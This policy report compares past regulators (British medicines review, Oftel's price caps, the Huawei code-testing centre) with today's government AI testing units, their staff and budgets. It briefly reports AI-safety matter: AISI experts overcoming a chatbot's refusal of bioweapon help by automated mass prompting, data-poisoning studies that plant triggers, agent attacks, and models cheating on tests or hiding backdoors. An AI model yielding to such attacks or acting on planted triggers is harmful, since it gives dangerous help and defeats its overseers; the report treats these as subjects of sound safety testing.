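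The committee was a cheap source of expertise. Its members already had jobs, so the government did not have to compete for them or offer them a career. It needed only their judgment on a file that somebody else had prepared. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) put the average time for the final decision at under three months and claimed that the committee had not made "a single important boob". The article was a polemic against the new law, and outsiders could not easily check its claims, because the committee did not customarily name the drugs that companies submitted to it, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard (1972)). Most of the assessors had worked in industry. This probably made them better at spotting a weak file, but it may have made them more sympathetic to the people who wrote it.

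The companies cooperated partly because they knew that if one of them defied the committee, the government would have to legislate. AI developers now give governments voluntary access to their models under a similar, though much vaguer, threat.

The government had intended from the beginning to replace the voluntary scheme with legislation, and no scandal forced the change. Labour, which came to power in 1964, had opposed relying on goodwill. An inquiry under Lord Sainsbury reported in 1967, and the Medicines Act followed in 1968. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, companies now needed a certificate before running trials and a licence before selling a new drug, and the regulator had to consider efficacy as well as safety. A voluntary committee might have asked for such evidence, but it would have struggled to make a company with a lot to lose provide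 it.

When the Act took effect in 1971 and made review compulsory, the health department set up a Medicines Division with a larger, permanent staff of full-time scientists to review companies' data. The part-time outside experts stayed on in a new advisory committee above this staff.

The law at first covered only new drugs, and thousands of older ones stayed on sale without review. A committee began reviewing them in 1975 and did not finish until 1990, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, which concerns one of them, a hormone pregnancy test. Hartley and Maynard (1982) found that the new rules delayed clinical trials, and even discussed a return to the voluntary scheme. By then the government had cut the delays by exempting suitable trials from needing a certificate, which was more sensible than giving up the power to refuse.

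British ministers are formally the licensing authority for medicines. The Department of Health (1998) described the expert committee's role as advising ministers on quality, safety and efficacy. The committee seldom disagreed openly. It held no formal votes on licensing particular drugs in 1991 or 1997, and its minutes did not record whether a member had stayed away because of a conflict of interest. The present regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, keeps much the same structure. Its staff assess applications, a commission of outside experts advises on harder cases, and the agency decides on ministers' behalf. A generalist minister can hold final responsibility for thousands of technical decisions because specialists make nearly all of them. The EU's scientific panel for AI also relies on outside experts, but it has no comparable licensing system to advise.

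### What AI lacks

Regulators can judge a heart drug because they largely agree that success means patients live longer. There is no such endpoint for whether a model has hidden aims. Even for hacking, AISI had to design its own simulated networks and define what counted as a completed attack on them. A company and a government could each choose a reasonable test and reach opposite conclusions.

Drug trials also follow a standard design. If a company randomly assigns half its patients to a placebo, an outside statistician can judge how strong the evidence is. AI evaluations have no standard design, and their results depend partly on the testers' skill and equipment. Testers also cannot safely reproduce the conditions for a catastrophe, so they have to infer what a model might do in them, whereas the FDA can see what a drug does to 3,000 volunteers.

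The third difficulty is that the product keeps changing. A pill that the FDA approved in 2016 contains the same molecule today, but an AI model can change while keeping its name, as Claude Mythos Preview did, and a customer can connect it to tools that its developer never tested. Models' hacking abilities have also changed a great deal in less than the six months that a priority review takes.

Carpenter himself doubts that the FDA's methods would transfer easily to frontier AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that approval regulation fits frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approving models before release, but recommends that governments put other measures in place first.

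These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's approval process now, but weaker reasons to leave companies in control of the evidence. Controlled trials were still fairly new in 1962, and the FDA helped make them standard partly because companies could not sell a drug without its approval. An AI regulator could start by requiring the full test records and asking for whatever was missing. Kelsey did roughly this with thalidomide, before anyone had agreed on how to test a drug for birth defects.

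## Telecommunications: reliance on company information and vendor-funded testing

Medicines regulators can make a company wait while they collect evidence, because its drug is not yet on sale, but a telephone network is already running and the country can't do without it. From 1984 British officials had to limit the prices of British Telecom (BT), which knew far more than they did about its costs. A small office did this fairly well with a rule that needed little information. From 2003 officials also had to decide whether equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, was safe to use in the country's networks. No such rule could show whether the equipment was secure, so the government needed people who could read the code.

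### The engineers stayed with BT

For most of the twentieth century, the state employed the engineers who designed and ran Britain's telephone network. When ministers sold just over half of BT to investors in 1984, those engineers and BT's research laboratories went with the company. The government still had communications engineers elsewhere, notably at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, but they did not regulate telephone companies.

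That job went to the Office of Telecommunications (Oftel), which opened on 1 July 1984, according to Oftel's *Resource Accounts 2003* (2004). Its first head, Sir Bryan Carsberg, was a professor of accounting. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) suggests that ministers chose an academic to emphasise the regulator's independence. Carsberg could pick his own staff, but the Treasury had to approve their number and terms, even though a levy on telephone companies covered most of Oftel's costs. In 1995/96 the office still had only about 161 people, according to Hansard (1996).

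### How a price cap works

American regulators traditionally limited a telephone company's profits by setting prices to cover its costs plus what they considered a fair return for investors. Cowan explains in *Price-cap regulation* that officials had to examine the costs in detail, and that the company had little reason to reduce them because it expected the regulator to respond by cutting prices.

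Britain's industry department proposed something similar for BT. Its minister, Patrick Jenkin, wanted "regulation with a light rein" and asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to compare the options. Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, recalls that he adapted an idea from an abandoned plan to raise money for BT, under which it would have kept its price rises at least two percentage points below inflation. His version was:

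maximum average price rise = RPI − X

RPI is inflation measured by the Retail Price Index, and X is a number that the government or regulator fixes for several years. BT's first X was 3.

If inflation is 5% a year and a customer pays £100 for calls and line rental, BT can raise the price by 2% each year. After five years the price is about £110, compared with about £128 if it had risen with inflation, so the customer pays 13.5% less in real terms. To check that BT has obeyed the rule, Oftel needs the inflation figure, BT's prices and a record of how much customers buy of each service, but it doesn't need to know what a telephone exchange should cost.

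Now suppose the service cost BT £90 to provide at the start, and BT finds enough savings to cut this cost by 1% a year despite inflation. After five years its profit has grown from £10 to nearly £25. BT keeps the extra money until the next review, so it has a good reason to look for savings that Oftel would never have found.

But Oftel needs to know BT's costs when it next sets X. If it had known that BT could save so much, it could have set X at 6 and passed the savings on to customers. If it sets X too high, the company might be unable to invest. A company under a cap can also save money by letting its service get worse, which its price list won't show.

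### The return of the cost question

Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on the first X within weeks, but they took about 15 months. The Treasury wanted a figure between 3 and 5, perhaps even 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. Littlechild saw the choice as essentially political. A higher X meant lower bills, but investors would pay less for the company.

Later decisions relied more on cost forecasts. In 1987 Littlechild sat on a panel of the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, a competition body, that advised on charges at Manchester Airport. The commission used the airport's financial model to choose X and accepted the airport's assumptions, though it thought some of them cautious. METR similarly depended on Anthropic's evidence when it reviewed the company's risk report.

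Large profits also made the cap hard to defend. When Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, reset the price caps of 14 distribution companies in 1993–95, newspapers complained that he was letting the companies keep too much profit. He reopened the review and tightened the caps. In his view, he was trying to reward efficiency while the media demanded limits on profit.

Oftel had a useful source of information in Mercury, BT's only national competitor for most of the 1980s. Spiller and Vogelsang report that Mercury sent Oftel its own recommendations each time the regulator changed BT's licence, although the law didn't require Mercury's involvement. A rival has its own interests, but it understands the business and will readily point out weak arguments. AI developers could scrutinise one another's arguments in the same way. It would be much harder to cap AI risk than BT's prices, because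 officials can read prices off a list but can't observe a model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

Oftel also had less power than a medicines regulator. To change BT's licence against the company's wishes, Oftel had to convince the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, and it lost one such case over premium-rate chatlines. Each price cap lasted only four or five years. If Oftel had no new cap in place when the old one expired, BT could in principle charge what it liked, so delay helped the company.

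### Building up specialists

Oftel grew from 176 staff in 1998 to 236 in 2002, and its staff costs rose from £6.1 million to £10.7 million, according to Hansard. Cost per head rose by about 31%, compared with 14% at the Radiocommunications Agency, which managed the radio spectrum. Oftel was probably hiring more senior or better-qualified people, though the figures don't include their specialities. In January 2001, two of its 11 senior staff had had long careers in the telecoms industry, and five had worked in regulation or competition policy (Hansard 2001). That mix was reasonable for regulating prices and competition, which was most of Oftel's work, but poor for finding faults in BT's equipment.

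Britain's telecoms regulator gained many more technical staff through a merger. Ofcom took over from Oftel, the Radiocommunications Agency and three broadcasting regulators at the end of 2003. The National Audit Office's *The creation of Ofcom* (2006) examined the merger for lessons that could help other regulators. The Radiocommunications Agency had 573 staff in 2002, more than twice as many as Oftel, and needed engineers for its work on radio interference. Merging offices is a fairly quick way to build a technical regulator, but it only moves specialists whom the state already employs.

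The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has an engineering office and a laboratory in Maryland. Its engineers can judge whether a transmitter will interfere with other equipment, but that skill is of limited use in working out what a telephone company's costs should be. The number of engineers at the FCC is therefore a poor guide to its ability to regulate prices. In 1989 the FCC, which was much larger than Oftel, also put AT&T under a price cap.

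### How Huawei got into the network

In 2003 BT told officials that Huawei wanted to supply equipment for BT's £10 billion network upgrade. The two companies signed a contract in 2005, but officials did not raise the security risks with ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013).

The Cabinet Office at first told this committee of parliamentarians that the government had no power to block the deal, so ministers had nothing to decide. It later acknowledged that it did. Officials had known this, but thought that using the power would do too much damage to trade, public finances and diplomacy. They may have been right, but ministers should have been the ones to weigh that damage against national security. Patricia Hewitt, then the trade secretary, discussed the contract with BT because of its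 effect on competition, and officials still didn't mention security to her. They failed to recognise that the decision needed a minister, which is something generalists are supposed to be good at.

By 2010 other British operators were also buying from Huawei. The government asked the company to pay for a centre where specialists could examine its products, and the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei had a commercial reason to agree, because it wanted to show other governments that they could trust it.

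The centre started slowly. It needed two sets of code to assess the equipment fully, and Huawei only began releasing both in March 2012. In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all UK nationals, and a director who had been a senior GCHQ official. Only three of the five operators that used Huawei equipment used the centre.

### Testers on Huawei's payroll

The Intelligence and Security Committee was surprised to learn that Huawei employed the staff of the centre that checked its products. It thought "a self-policing arrangement" was very unlikely to provide enough assurance, and wanted GCHQ to employ them instead. The UK Government (2013) agreed to have the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, review the centre.

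Darroch decided that the centre's staff should stay with Huawei. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the main reason was that Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have made it harder to show the code to outsiders. To protect the centre's independence, Darroch recommended closer supervision, with GCHQ leading the appointment of senior staff.

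An Oversight Board began work in 2014, chaired by Ciaran Martin, a senior GCHQ official who later ran its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government and the telephone operators. If members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say. The NCSC approved the testing programme and reviewed the testers' competence. All permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, and three recruits who failed it in 2017 had to leave.

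Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. It found no major concerns, but its audits did not cover the quality of the testing or whether the arrangement was a good idea.

### Code that did not match

The centre examined individual products and how operators combined them in their networks. It completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018, when it had 38 staff. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

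The testers read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries, the versions a computer builds from that code to run on the equipment. To confirm that the two matched, the testers had to build the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary Huawei had delivered. They couldn't do this reliably, because Huawei's own build process did not produce consistent results. They could therefore examine the code thoroughly and still not know whether the networks were running it.

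The HCSEC Oversight Board already knew about the problem in 2017, but it still concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". The following year it offered "only limited assurance". By then, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the testers and Huawei had made one product build consistently. No British operator could use that version.

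The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was harsher. The board saw "no material progress" on the earlier problems, and the testers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in a year. They also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security component, from four releases. The newer version had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

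Huawei had required its programmers to follow secure coding rules since 2013, but the testers found instructions in the code that replaced a safe command with an unsafe one during compilation. Someone who read only the company's rules, or searched the code for the forbidden command, could easily have missed this. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improvements over five years, but the board said this was only a proposed budget for activities not yet specified.

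The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) went further and claimed the board had confirmed that its equipment contained no "backdoors" (secret ways in). The board had not confirmed this, and the testers could not rule out backdoors because they could not match the code to the equipment.

The committee's fear of self-policing proved largely misplaced, since people paid by Huawei produced some of the most damaging public evidence about its engineering. They had security clearance, supervisors at GCHQ and a board that published its conclusions, so the case only weakly supports vendor-paid testing without those protections. Their findings also took time to gain acceptance. The centre had described many of the faults in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings.

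AI testers face a similar matching problem when a developer changes a model but keeps its name. They also can't check a model against established rules for good programming, the way the centre's staff could check source code.

### What ministers did in 2020

The board had no power over what operators bought, so the decision fell to ministers. On 28 January 2020, ten months after the harsher report, they let operators keep using Huawei equipment within limits, and one of the conditions was that the centre continue its work.

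In May the United States tightened its sanctions, making it harder for Huawei to obtain chips that relied on American technology. The NCSC feared that it and the centre would no longer be able to provide enough assurance about some products, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). On 14 July the UK government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

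The timing suggests that the sanctions, not the poor code, prompted the ban. But the earlier findings probably made the sanctions matter more. In 2019 the board explained that it could give even limited assurance only because the testers knew the defects in Britain's existing equipment fairly well. If Huawei had to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, much of that knowledge would lose its value.

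The testers had given ministers good evidence that nobody could vouch for the equipment in the long term, but they could not tell them how much risk to accept, or how to weigh that risk against relations with Washington and Beijing and the cost of replacing equipment. Ministers answered those questions differently in January and July, although Huawei's engineering had hardly changed in between.

In 2020, Huawei supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's standard for matching source code to products, and fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of its software. Operators would be running some of that software for years, so the centre kept testing it.

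## In-house technical units for frontier AI

In 2018 the centre that checked Huawei's equipment had 38 staff, all paid by Huawei. Britain, the United States and the EU have instead put testers on the public payroll to check frontier AI. The American unit has by far the least money, even though most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States.

### What a testing unit does

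A testing unit needs a fairly narrow mandate, because even a hundred people can't examine everything that might go wrong with AI. When ministers renamed AISI in 2025, they also reduced the range of subjects it covers. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the minister responsible explained that AISI would leave bias and freedom of speech to other teams and concentrate on the most serious risks. The change disappointed people who worry about biased AI, but it let AISI keep its researchers on a few subjects, such as hacking and biological weapons.

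The unit also needs software to run its tests. AISI wrote its own, called Inspect, and lets anyone use it for free. A researcher gives Inspect a set of tasks, a model and a rule for scoring the answers. The software sends each task to the model, lets it use tools inside a sealed-off computer, records every step and scores the result. Researchers elsewhere can then run the same test on another model, or read the record to see whether the model cheated.

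The software does not remove the need for skilled people. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants a bigger American unit, points out that a model's score depends increasingly on its "scaffolding", the tools and instructions that testers wrap around it. Testers have to try several arrangements to find the model's best performance. Then someone has to read possibly hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved the problem properly, tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

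In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, but these are probably most useful for experiments on models it can download, because closed models such as Claude run on computers that their developers control.

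The unit needs security engineers to contain the models. It also needs staff to negotiate with companies, arrange vetting, manage grants and explain results to ministers, and a good generalist can do most of these jobs.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, measured its early growth oddly, by adding up its researchers' years of experience. In June 2023 the lone researcher at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the Taskforce counted more than 50. The measure is flattering, but the team had grown quickly. It called itself a start-up inside government, although the Treasury's usual spending controls applied to it and the department's top official remained responsible for its accounts.

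AISI is a directorate, an ordinary division of a government department, rather than a separate legal body like the Office for Nuclear Regulation. This made it quick to set up, but it also lets ministers move or reshape it without asking Parliament to change the law.

AISI likely has at least 250 staff, though this estimate relies on an older figure. In August 2025, AISI said it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, as Transformer reported. In May 2026, a New York Times article in The Star gave "roughly 100 employees". AISI had almost certainly not lost more than half its staff, and the newspaper probably mistook the number of technical staff for the total. In the annual report and accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) put the technical staff alone at over 100, and AISI lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its "100+ technical staff".

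In August 2025, AISI had about 160 non-technical staff and about 90 technical staff. Although it is Britain's most technical AI body, it employs many people for the skills that generalists have, because it has to obtain models from companies and get its findings into government as well as run tests.

DSIT included £240 million for AISI in its research budget for the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year, but AISI gives its funding as £66 million a year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million, which would raise the average to £90 million if AISI spent it over the same four years. The two sums total £360 million, the same figure that The Star had reported in May. This may be a coincidence, or some of the money announced in October may not have been new.

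Funding for several years is more useful to a testing unit than the same money approved one year at a time. AISI can offer jobs it knows it can pay for and start building simulated networks it won't use until much later.

By March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, roughly one a month since it began. Its test of Claude Mythos Preview is the best known, but much of its work is research that no single company asked for. In June a minister told MPs that AISI had run a large study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that it later misbehaves when triggered. The minister also said AISI had run the largest study yet of attacks on AI agents, which found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities (UK Parliament, 2026). AISI can also pay outside researchers from a grant fund of more than £15 million.

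The testers usually report weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, was 25 in May 2026. A civil service that ties responsibility to seniority would rarely give someone that young such a job. The Star also reports that AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders can judge only part of what it produces.

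AISI has at least been willing to publish unwelcome conclusions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November the institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that it saw no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

### Keeping people at AISI

There is little evidence on retention. DSIT lost 12.8% of its core staff in 2025/26, and about half of them left the civil service. AISI could manage losing technical staff at that rate, but a department-wide average is a poor guide to turnover among researchers whom AI companies want to hire. A turnover figure for AISI's researchers alone would be much more useful than another headcount.

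According to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, rigid promotion structures can frustrate staff, and security vetting can stop recent arrivals in Britain from sharing what they know in classified meetings, even after AISI has hired them.

The rules on taking outside jobs after leaving are fairly loose. Civil servants below the senior grades may need the department's permission for up to a year after they leave, and senior ones for up to two years. DSIT approved all 33 applications it received in 2025/26, 12 with conditions. These figures cover the whole department, so they don't show how many people moved from testing AI companies to working for one.

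Joining a government unit can also be costly. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026. A government that needs former insiders can't count on finding many who would give up that much.

AISI's leadership has changed several times. Ollie Ilott, the generalist who ran the Taskforce, became an interim director general in the department in August 2025. By May 2026 Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, was interim director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from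 AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors. This turnover looks less worrying because Geoffrey Irving, an early recruit from Google DeepMind, was still chief scientist under Beaumont, and a change of director probably disrupts a testing unit less than a change of research head.

In July 2026 the new Burnham government abolished DSIT and decided to move AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum. He warned that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. October's extra money suggests that ministers did not intend to weaken AISI, but they had moved it within three years of creating it.

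### The American centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and compare American models with foreign ones. Its tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's page *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*.

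CAISI's task of defending American companies abroad conflicts with its other tasks, because it gives the centre a reason not to embarrass those companies at home. Japan's old nuclear regulator had a similar conflict, since it belonged to a ministry that promoted reactors, and that arrangement ended badly. CAISI's conflict is milder because it can't license or ban a model.

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts the figure at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which CAISI could spend over two years. AISI has several times as much by either figure.

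Almost everyone in Washington who has spoken about the centre's funding wants to increase it. The president's budget request for 2027 included $27 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, sponsored a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year and make it permanent in law, and a House committee approved it unanimously. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount as an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, agreed in July that the centre could use more resources and said recruiting testers was especially hard because they could easily earn more elsewhere.

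The centre had staffing problems as well as money problems in 2026. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the head of NIST was still doing the job on an acting basis in November. Other staff had also left.

The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It had published at least one assessment that summer, of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Unpublished tests can still be useful to officials, but outside researchers can't find the mistakes in them, and good testers may prefer to work somewhere that publishes.

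OpenAI was among those asking for the centre to have more money. This is not improper in itself. Like Huawei, an American AI company might want to show that its products have passed a respected government test. But it means that firms the centre tests support a bigger budget, and they may not support more stable leadership or a duty to publish.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office opened in 2024 and has well over 100 responsibilities. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it enforces a law. Transformer, citing figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, reported that the office had a budget of €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which AISI began. The office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in 2024. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year.

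Two of its units do most of the work on frontier AI. One handles regulation and compliance, and the other examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In August 2026 these units together had 71 staff, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to become available during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

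Outsiders have asked for many more staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (quoted in Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. That is 69% of Pour Demain's figure and 56% of Voss's, though the three counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

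It's hard to say whether 160 or 200 is the right number. Workload may be a better guide. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so 71 staff comes to fewer than three per company. Firms that refused to sign, most prominently Meta, aren't in that count and can expect more questions from the office. A recent change to the AI Act also gave the office extra work, including supervising products that a company builds on its own models.

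By August 2026 the office had filled one important gap by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its chief scientific adviser. The appointment may have taken as long as 20 months after applications closed, and several generations of frontier models came out in that time.

Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger, and its members had years of experience with competition cases. Brussels has many lawyers who know how to demand documents, run a procedure and defend a decision in court, and the office can borrow their methods. But a lawyer who can force a company to hand over its test results may not be able to judge whether the tests were any good.

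| | Part of | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DSIT until July 2026, then assigned to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Over 100 technical (March 2026); about 250 in all (August 2025) | £60 million to £66 million a year, plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISSI | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | A "tiny" division, according to the Associated Press | $10 million a year |
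| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 125 (autumn 2025); 71 in the two main frontier AI units (August 2026) | €46.5 million |

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes, according to The Star. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organise the visit, said AISI had become a template for others. But matching AISI's 100 technical staff is much harder than setting up an institute, and an institute without many testers or early access to models would have little to add to what AISI publishes.

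### What a unit costs

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what the American centre needs. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and other running costs, which gives $351,360, or about $350,000 per person. It adds 10% for further overheads. On top of that subtotal it allows another 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing power:

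$351,360 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000 per person

IFP priced two versions of the centre. The limited one would cost $26 million a year and would run basic tests and write baseline standards, but have little time for industry or foreign partners. The equipped one would cost $84 million a year and could do everything assigned to the centre in the Trump administration's AI plan. At $456,000 per person, these budgets would support about 57 and 184 people, compared with about 22 on the present $10 million budget.

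The allowance for computing power looks low. It is about $5.7 million a year in the $84 million version, and AISI has since warned that the best tests may be costly. If computing took 32% of the subtotal instead of 8%, with everything else unchanged, each person would cost about $549,000.

| Yearly budget | Staff if computing is 8% | Staff if computing is 32% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (present allocation) | 22 | 18 |
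| $26 million (limited version) | 57 | 47 |
| $84 million (equipped version) | 184 | 153 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 219 | 182 |

The equipped version would either lose 31 people or need about $101 million to keep them all. Obernolte's figure would then pay for almost exactly the staff that IFP wanted.

The multiplier of 1.8, which IFP took from NIST's accounts, is also open to question. NIST runs physical laboratories, so its running costs per employee may be higher than those of a unit of programmers. The multiplier also makes better pay look more expensive than it is. In the model, each extra $10,000 of salary adds more than $23,000 to the budget, but paying a researcher more doesn't raise costs such as office space.

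The weakest assumption is that tests will last for years. Developing tests and standards accounts for $24.6 million of the $52 million staff cost of the four main areas of work. IFP expects most of this work to come at the start, because tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", after which the staff could move to other jobs. AISI's experience suggests that tests become outdated sooner, since models went from failing its expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them within about a year. A test that nearly every model passes can't show which model is more dangerous, so staff would have to keep developing new ones.

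Even so, the total is plausible. AISI's £66 million works out to £264,000, or about $350,000, for each of its 250 people, and AISI gets some of its computing power from national facilities. The total is also small for NIST, which has about $1.1 billion a year for its laboratories and can reallocate roughly 70% of it. The equipped centre would take about 11% of that flexible part. Other NIST work would lose money, but the Commerce Department would not have to wait for Congress.

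IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a charity through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects. That deserves more caution, because a donor that dislikes a test result can stop giving, unlike a drug company that owes the FDA a fee.

### AI tools as testers

A unit can get more out of its staff by having AI do part of the testing. AISI already automates some attacks on safeguards. In May 2026 a reporter watched four of its experts ask a chatbot for help in making a biological weapon. When the chatbot refused, the experts used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, far more than they could have typed by hand in one sitting, and it eventually gave them what they wanted.

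AI can also read the records that tests produce, although it can miss an incident, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins showed. Little public evidence yet shows how many testers such tools could replace. They seem more useful for repeating an attack or sorting records than for deciding what to test, which needs somebody who understands the danger.

The best tools come from the companies under scrutiny. If AISI used Claude to mark tests of Claude, the marking model might miss the same kinds of errors that the tested model makes. The supplier could also change the tool partway through a series of tests, raise its price or withdraw it. Unless the contract prevented this, the company might see the government's test questions on its computers.

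The British government has already accepted a large dependence of this kind in biosecurity. HM Treasury announced that the government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In the same announcement, it promised to cut Britain's dependence on other countries. The lab will not judge the two companies' safety claims, so there is no direct conflict. But its scientists will build their methods around the companies' products, and when the credits run out, the government will have to pay for the models or rebuild those methods.

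A testing unit could avoid some of this by using one company's model to check another's, though it would still depend on a developer. It could also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The AI Security Institute found that two of the leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in most of 2025. Models that far behind would probably be good enough to sort through test records. Both are Chinese, however, and part of CAISI's job is to look for backdoors in models like these, so a government would have to test either one before using it to check other models.

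## Secondment, fixed-term appointments and part-time expert panels

A government that can't hire enough AI specialists permanently can borrow some. A non-profit might lend it a researcher for two years, or a professor might give it a few days a month. The government gets recent knowledge at a price it can afford, but the specialist will leave, perhaps for an employer with a stake in the government's decisions.

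### Ways to borrow a specialist

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and some non-profits. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program*. Someone who has served four continuous years must return to their home employer for at least 12 months before taking another assignment.

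The two organisations generally share the cost based on how much each benefits, according to guidance from the NIH, the US government's medical research agency. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel office, also allows part-time and occasional assignments, so a professor could keep teaching. But the Act excludes companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI would not qualify, though a non-profit such as METR might.

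The European Commission takes on seconded national experts, mostly from the governments of member states. The home employer keeps paying the salary and the Commission adds an allowance. These experts cost the Commission little and know how their own governments work, but few national administrations can lend anyone who has tested a frontier model.

In a "tour of duty", the government hires someone directly for a fixed period, often from industry. AISI appoints people this way when it makes exceptions to open competition. The recruit doesn't have to please a former employer, but will soon need another job and so may want to please prospective employers.

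Charities also pay for fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places fellows with technical knowledge in federal agencies and congressional offices. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. A government that accepts free staff should ask who is paying them and why, although the investment does not show that any fellow favoured Anthropic.

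| Route | Who pays | Usual length | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Agency and home employer share the cost | Up to two years, plus two more | Returns to the home employer |
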